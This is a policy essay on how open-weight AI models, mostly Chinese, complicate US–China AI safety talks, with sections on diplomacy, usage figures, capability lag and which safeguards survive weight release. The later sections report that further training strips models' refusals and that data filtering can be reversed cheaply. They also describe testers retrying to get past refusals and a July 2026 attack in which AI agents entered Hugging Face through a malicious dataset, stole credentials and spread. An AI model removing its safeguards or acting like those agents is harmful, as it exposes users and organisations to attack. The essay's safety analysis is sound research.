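# Open-weight AI models as a bargaining issue between the United States and China

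## Open-weight models and the US–China talks on AI risk

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and in 2024 their governments began official talks about the dangers. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish most of their best models as files that anyone can download, while leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep theirs on servers they control and sell access. Many proposed safety rules are designed for the American arrangement, in which a company can monitor how customers use its model and shut it off if something goes wrong. Because Chinese developers publish their models, accepting such rules could be much harder for China than for the United States. If so, the two governments will probably fail to reach some agreements, no matter how worried both are.

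### Terms

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people loosely call such models "open source", though developers often publish the weights without the training data. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. The developer can change or withdraw that service, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

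*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is already a diplomatic grievance. It costs far less than reaching the same level unaided. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless".

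A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model or to stop the model itself from acting dangerously. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others, such as monitoring customers' requests, are part of the service around the model and exist only where somebody runs that service.

*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them. A pacing agreement would hold several companies or countries to such a limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

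*Export controls* are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or models to foreigners, or otherwise giving them access. In November 2026, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

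### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks go back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recounts. The governments held one meeting through this channel, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Washington sent technology officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Beijing's delegation was led by a diplomat, Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The two governments' accounts of the meeting reflected this difference. The Americans described an exchange on AI safety and risk management and said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese account included a protest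 against American restrictions on China's AI industry, which in practice meant the chip controls. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

Six months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so publicly. This was the first substantive AI commitment between the two countries, but it was narrow and required nothing of any company. It was also easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted to give that decision to a machine.

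### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by a US president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May led with trade and a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Lim and Kok reported that the leaders discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it.

The visit did influence who ran the later AI talks. During it, Trump and Xi chartered two standing bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. When the AI talks resumed in September, they were run by the same officials who ran the economic relationship.

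### New York and Washington, September 2026

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official bilateral talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, which might next meet in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that a first dialogue had taken place.

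Each side was now represented by a senior economic official, so the two were no longer mismatched in that sense, as they had been in Geneva. But neither official was an AI specialist, and both also handled tariffs and market access. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead recommends regular contact between technical experts in the relevant agencies, held separately from any talks on export controls and without trading concessions. That separation is harder to keep when economic negotiators run the channel. According to Roytburg, loosening the chip controls was among Xi's main requests that same week.

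Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press story, interpreted this as a claim that both countries opposed guardrails. Standing beside Trump some hours later, Xi did not repeat that claim and spoke instead of a shared responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control".

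The White House published the agreed outcome late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. The two countries set up a dialogue about the dangers and advantages of super intelligence, which the fact sheet shortens to SI, and planned to hold the next round by November 2026. They "also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a Yonhap report, quotes the passage.

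Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets out China's own numbered list, which agrees in substance with the American text on AI. The summary in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", a next round in November and a channel for incidents. One small discrepancy is that the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese summary uses "AI" throughout and records no such agreement.

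The two texts match on substance, which is better evidence of agreement than anything else in this history. They commit the governments to talk and to set up a way to reach each other. Neither text requires a government to regulate developers, or a developer to test or delay a model. The American side made clear that this was deliberate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, though the analysts it cited valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

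Lim and Kok noted that Beijing objects to measures that might stop it catching up. Distillation, the biggest American grievance, does not appear in the AI item of either list. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, suggested to Lim and Kok that distillation and the weaponisation of AI could come up at later meetings, once the parties trust each other more.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete result of the talks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The American proposal in New York was limited to incidents that threaten national security, but the published wording sets no threshold.

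Commenting on the American proposal before the Washington summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires no strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Sun said that named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a narrow, voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, which officials would use routinely so that it works when they need it. The channel would cover shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Hostile acts that one government attributes to the other would go through other channels.

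Earlier hotlines give reason to doubt that the channel will work. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, whom Lim and Kok also interviewed, thinks the channel is an easily achievable confidence-building measure but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively. He also pointed out that it does not include the companies.

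That absence matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. When a closed model goes wrong, its developer usually has records of what happened and can tell its government, which can then tell the other government. When a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, in July 2026, the incident had an identifiable company behind it. But if someone in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, alters it and uses it in an attack, the Chinese developer may have no record of it, and Beijing may learn of it from the news. Neither government has indicated who would have to report such a case, or whether it would count.

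The theft of weights that a company keeps secret is serious and an obvious subject for an alert, but such an alert would not apply to open-weight models, because anyone may download their weights.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said in prepared remarks on 10 November that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the remarks from Reuters. His forecast came from the US side alone and went beyond the September text, which does not mention testing.

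On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

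China's readout, the official summary of the meeting, devotes one sentence to AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no agreement on AI, and it does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or the testing of models.

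Everything else about AI in Shenzhen comes from officials' comments to reporters or from press reports, and the accounts are hard to reconcile, most clearly on "guardrails". In September Trump wanted none and said China agreed. Two months later, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish some, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Yet on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two reports could both be right if Trump objects to rules from international bodies but is willing to settle a few things with Xi directly, a reading that fits Kratsios's remark in September. But China's readout does not contain the word "guardrails", and until a text is published, the term describes a topic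 of discussion rather than a commitment.

The understanding on military AI is firmer, though it rests on one official's account. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he described a much narrower commitment, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's readout records no such agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

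"Human control" has had at least three meanings in these talks. In Lima it concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Bessent's account of Shenzhen it concerns military operations, and in Xi's speeches it covers the development of AI in general. Only the last meaning, which is also the vaguest, could apply to the release of an open-weight model. A critic of open release could argue that developers give up control of a model when they publish it, and a defender could answer that control stays with humans because it passes to the users.

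### Open-weight models in the published outcomes

None of the published outcomes mentions open-weight models. The AI passages in the September fact sheet and the Chinese list leave them out, as does the readout from Shenzhen. The Lima statement was about nuclear weapons.

On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in the United States, the UN Security Council heard from Amodei, Altman and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. By Roytburg's account, Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. Delangue told the council that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself during the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked its staff, who turned to an open model from China. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI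 cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Two days later, Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and a channel, which resemble only the alert system, the last and least intrusive part of Amodei's plan.

The most likely explanation for the silence is that nothing agreed so far required the two governments to address open-weight models. They can exchange views or set up an emergency line without deciding who may download what. Testing before release is the first item on which the difference between open and closed models would be hard to avoid. If a closed model does badly in a test, or someone discovers a danger a month after launch, its developer can still restrict the service. The developer of an open-weight model can't keep it from the public after release, so a shared testing standard with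 any force would amount to a rule about what Chinese companies may publish. Bessent spoke only of exchanging "best practices", which has no such force. Brookings would leave release restrictions until slow confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust".

Remarks by Treasury Secretary Bessent suggest the subject might also come up in the talks in a less friendly way. In the CNBC interview where he described the military understanding, he said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

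## What each country gains from open-weight models

A binding test before release would restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, because most Chinese developers reach customers by publishing their weights. Some of their engineers believe in open source on principle, but the companies also have commercial reasons to publish, starting with a shortage of chips.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

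An AI company needs chips both to train its next model and to run its current one for customers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this makes it hard for Chinese companies to do both at once. Publishing the weights helps because people who download a model run it on their own or rented chips.

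Free weights also attract users abroad. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released around the start of 2025, because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Pierre Baque, whose company sells AI design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia that many manufacturers in Europe and the United States use Chinese weights because they don't want to send critical data to Anthropic or OpenAI (republished by KrASIA). They would presumably be even less willing to send it to a closed service in China, so a Chinese developer that didn't release its weights would probably lose these customers.

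The attention that follows a strong release brings in money and staff. DeepSeek was a little-known lab that had grown out of a hedge fund, and Webster thinks its sudden fame showed other Chinese start-ups that an open release could help them attract investors and talent. DeepSeek's success also put pressure on competitors such as Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models. In June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

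Turning popularity into revenue is harder. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, hopes that people who build on its Qwen models will rent its computers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba business from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the start-up behind the GLM models, have no large cloud of their own. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies instead, and by one count at least 72 local government agencies were using them by March 2025.

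Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, earns money from its weights in two other ways. First, it sells access to a model before publishing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026 with full weights promised by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so for almost two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to pay Moonshot. Second, it charges large hosts. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it passes a threshold of $20 million, according to Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). Outsiders don't know whether such agreements bring in much money, which Lambert called a crucial question in *Podcast #21* (2026) because the answer may decide whether such releases continue.

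### How widely people use Chinese weights

The most commonly quoted figures are downloads from Hugging Face. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on the platform and counted each request for a model's files as a download. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama family. In August 2026 Alibaba put Qwen's total above three billion, presumably using a broader count.

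These totals are a poor guide to the number of users. Automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. China's lead is also less clear among large models, which are the most likely to worry safety negotiators. When Lambert and Brand compared models of similar size at the same age, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times their benchmark number of downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its benchmark.

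OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, gives a more direct measure of use by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which also covers closed models, reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That month DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, the first time an open-weight developer had led.

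Nikkei Asia's article gave DeepSeek a 27% share on OpenRouter and called it the most-used AI model in the world, but the figure can't support that claim. OpenRouter's data covers only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes people who buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Its customers have also chosen to shop around, and they may care more about price than most users do.

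None of these counts shows how much of the use is outside China, but *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides an estimate for science. It identified 157,446 papers published since January 2023 whose authors had used language models in their research. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 22% used Qwen. But after adjustment for other differences between the papers, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions and 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Chinese models therefore have foreign users, but fewer than the download totals suggest. Much of Qwen's use in science comes from researchers in China, who would presumably still have access to Chinese models if Beijing stopped open releases.

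### What the Chinese state gains

Beijing didn't plan all of this. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe the government's role mainly as creating good conditions for open development. But the government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 national AI plan, and it now has diplomatic reasons to want the releases to continue.

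China's main gain from open-weight models is its standing with developing countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and its action plan of July 2025, China called for equal rights to develop and use AI, in implicit contrast to American export controls and closed models. It makes a similar offer to African governments through the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation. Few of these governments could afford to train an advanced model, but they can use one whose weights are open. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, already markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. Xi Jinping endorsed open source again in a speech in July 2026.

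Some people expect the goodwill to turn into leverage. An unnamed lawyer told Nikkei Asia that open-source AI was "probably becoming China's new chokehold, alongside rare earths". The comparison is weak because China can stop shipping minerals but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. It could stop publishing new models, which would hurt more each year as the old ones fell behind. A Chinese company could also cut off a foreign customer that uses its cloud, but a government that runs a Chinese model on its own computers is much less exposed.

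Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which Webster thinks may appeal to leaders who resent the chip controls. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that each attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The discount may be shrinking. In August DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, and in October Moonshot charged as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, though that was still half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

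Chinese companies and the Chinese state gain different things, which matters for the talks. An agreement could compensate the companies for lost sales, for example with better access to chips. The state would be harder to compensate, because it would be embarrassed to withdraw, at Washington's request, something it has publicly promised to poorer countries.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

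Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The Wire China reported that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a well-known leaderboard for building website interfaces. But Fable 5 kept a clear lead on a test of professional knowledge work, according to Mozilla. A single leaderboard can therefore make an open-weight model seem as capable as the best closed models when it isn't.

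Researchers usually combine many tests and express the gap as a capability lag, the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, and its lag grew to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

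The estimated lag is longer for cyberattack skills. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, though they warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

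The two cyber estimates differ partly because the groups used different end dates. AISI counted from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch AI counted up to October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in March, so by AISI's method its lag would be about five months, within AISI's range.

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the simulated attack, where a model has to work through 32 steps in a company network without help, the lag was almost seven months. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence, because it had few such simulations and couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. *How far behind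 are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen, which would make the public tests somewhat understate the lag.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how far apart two models are in ability. A model can be only a few months behind and still lack the ability that most worries governments. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match them, and in October GLM-5.3 still scored below both.

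A reasonable estimate of the gap in late 2026 is three to four months for general ability and five to seven months for cyberattacks. The gap to the best models in existence is probably longer, because these estimates leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

### The American stake

Open-weight models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their money mainly by selling access to closed models. Many other American companies benefit from open-weight models, including some larger than those two.

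Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, so it gains when models are cheap and widely available. It publishes its own Nemotron models, and in the summer of 2026 it led the opposition after the Trump administration suggested banning Chinese open-weight models. Amazon has a similar interest because it rents out computers and makes its own chips. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters and is the strongest American open-weight model so far. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China in the long term. On release, Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

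Meta's Llama models were the most downloaded open-weight family until Qwen passed them in September 2025. In August 2026 Meta released another open model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay urging policymakers to support American open AI. Even OpenAI has a small stake in open-weight models through gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025.

American companies also build on Chinese weights. Meinhardt and colleagues found these models in wide use, both at established technology companies and at some of the most talked-about start-ups. If China stopped publishing, these companies could keep the weights they already have, but for anything better they would have to switch to an American model or pay for a closed service. American developers may struggle to fill the gap. Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026)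 that some developers that specialise in open weights have had trouble raising money, because investors see less profit in a model that anyone can download for free.

Hedlin wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on the problem, partly for the sake of diplomacy. He argues that if both countries had leading open-weight models, they would give up comparable things by agreeing to limits. Ergo is a step in that direction, but for now a limit on open release would cover most of China's best models and none of America's. It would also remove competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives have been among the most prominent supporters of a slower pace.

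### Alibaba's change of course

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own paid service. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba has the computers to serve many users itself, and it can sell other cloud services to the customers it attracts. That summer, it resumed publishing the weights of its top "Max" models with Qwen 3.8 and, like Moonshot, asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

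The first decision suggests that open release is partly a response to a shortage of chips. If Chinese developers had more chips, more of them could serve their own customers, and they would have more reason to keep their best models closed. Beijing wants looser chip controls and also wants to protect open releases, but looser controls might weaken the commercial case for those releases.

Alibaba's return to open weights shows that chips aren't the only factor. It had as much reason as before to sell cloud services, but a closed Qwen had to compete with the strong models that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai were giving away. Baidu had faced the same problem a year earlier. If this kind of competition keeps the weights open, a limit on all Chinese developers at once would hurt each of them less than being the only one to close its models. They would still lose foreign users to Ergo and other American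 open-weight models unless the limit applied to those too.

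## Which safeguards still work after a model's weights are released

Developers mostly can't keep a model safe after publishing its weights, which gives negotiators more reason to limit open releases. Safeguards in the service around a model aren't included in the download, and further training can remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

### What a developer loses at release

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, and a careful company that hosts the model may use them. But people who run the model on their own machines can easily switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

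A company that monitors how customers use its model can close the account of someone who repeatedly asks for help with break-ins. After release, the developer can monitor only the customers of its own service, and other hosts can monitor only theirs. For the largest models, this monitoring probably still covers most users, because few people have the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide that Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats misuse of such models as mainly a danger from well-resourced groups. But it adds that one skilled team could remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people without those skills could then use.

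Closed developers can also limit access, such as by offering a model's most sensitive abilities only to vetted customers. Once the weights are released, developers can limit use only through the licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

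When a problem appears after launch, developers usually update the model or withdraw it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to switch, and an attacker has no reason to. The developer can also delete the files from Hugging Face, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

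Models trained to refuse harmful requests still do so after their weights are downloaded, but further training can weaken those refusals. Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that these withstand thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 small open-weight models, five of them with extra protection, and found that every one could be made to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. Companies can also weaken refusals by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

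People also trick closed models into answering requests they are meant to refuse, and some customers have used a developer's fine-tuning service to weaken a hosted model's refusals. But a developer that finds out can close the account or fix the flaw.

### Building safeguards into the weights

The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a second program reviewed some of these so that harmless ones could be kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did much worse than the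 ordinary ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects.

The researchers then tried to undo the effect by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The effect lasted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after the main training. But the questions tested only factual knowledge, which is a small part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt, so a search tool might supply what the filter had removed.

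Ten thousand steps is also inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing for someone who had suitable text and knew how to use it. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They trained some of them without any viral proteins, which made them worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger ones. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

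The cost of restoring performance rose with the size of the model. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model a thousand times larger, roughly the size of Kimi K3, would cost about $80,000. This extrapolation is very rough, since a protein model isn't a chatbot, but it suggests that filtering could deter an amateur and would hardly slow down a government. Finding the right text might be harder than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues consider that an open question.

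Filtering training data seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science, but much less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction and warns that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to error. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Removing everything useful to a hacker would probably make a model a worse programming assistant, which few customers would want.

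*Modular training* is a newer variant that lets the developer keep the knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the method at the technology firm AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They add a small removable module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training mostly changes the virology module rather than the rest of the model. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the text.

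In the most realistic test, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module was nearly as effective as never training on the material, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. One training run produced five versions of the model, while filtering the training data required a separate run for each. The method also worked in models with 50 million to five billion parameters.

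A Chinese developer could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and sell the complete version to vetted laboratories. This would keep most of the benefits of open release, so Beijing might find it one of the easier safeguards to accept. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments, and the researchers haven't worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. Deleting a module may also be no more permanent than filtering, which Maiwald and colleagues reversed cheaply.

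### Government tests of Chinese models

The UK and US governments have tested several Chinese open-weight models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the results suggest that some of these models rarely refuse such tasks, even before anyone removes their safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly when asked to work out how a piece of software functioned. Testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

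AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. Moonshot released the weights four days later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

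The other test, which AISI had used before, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Moonshot's hosting restricted what the testers could do, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from the browser test alone. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and its builders had deliberately left a route through it. The testers also switched off the American models' service-level safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

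Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot therefore removed little protection by publishing the weights, at least in cybersecurity, but it gave up the chance to add effective protection later.

### Do open weights help defenders or attackers?

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when closed models' safeguards blocked the company's own staff from investigating it. The attacking agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff were trying to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which helped them finish in hours what would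 usually take days. The model ran on the company's own computers, which kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

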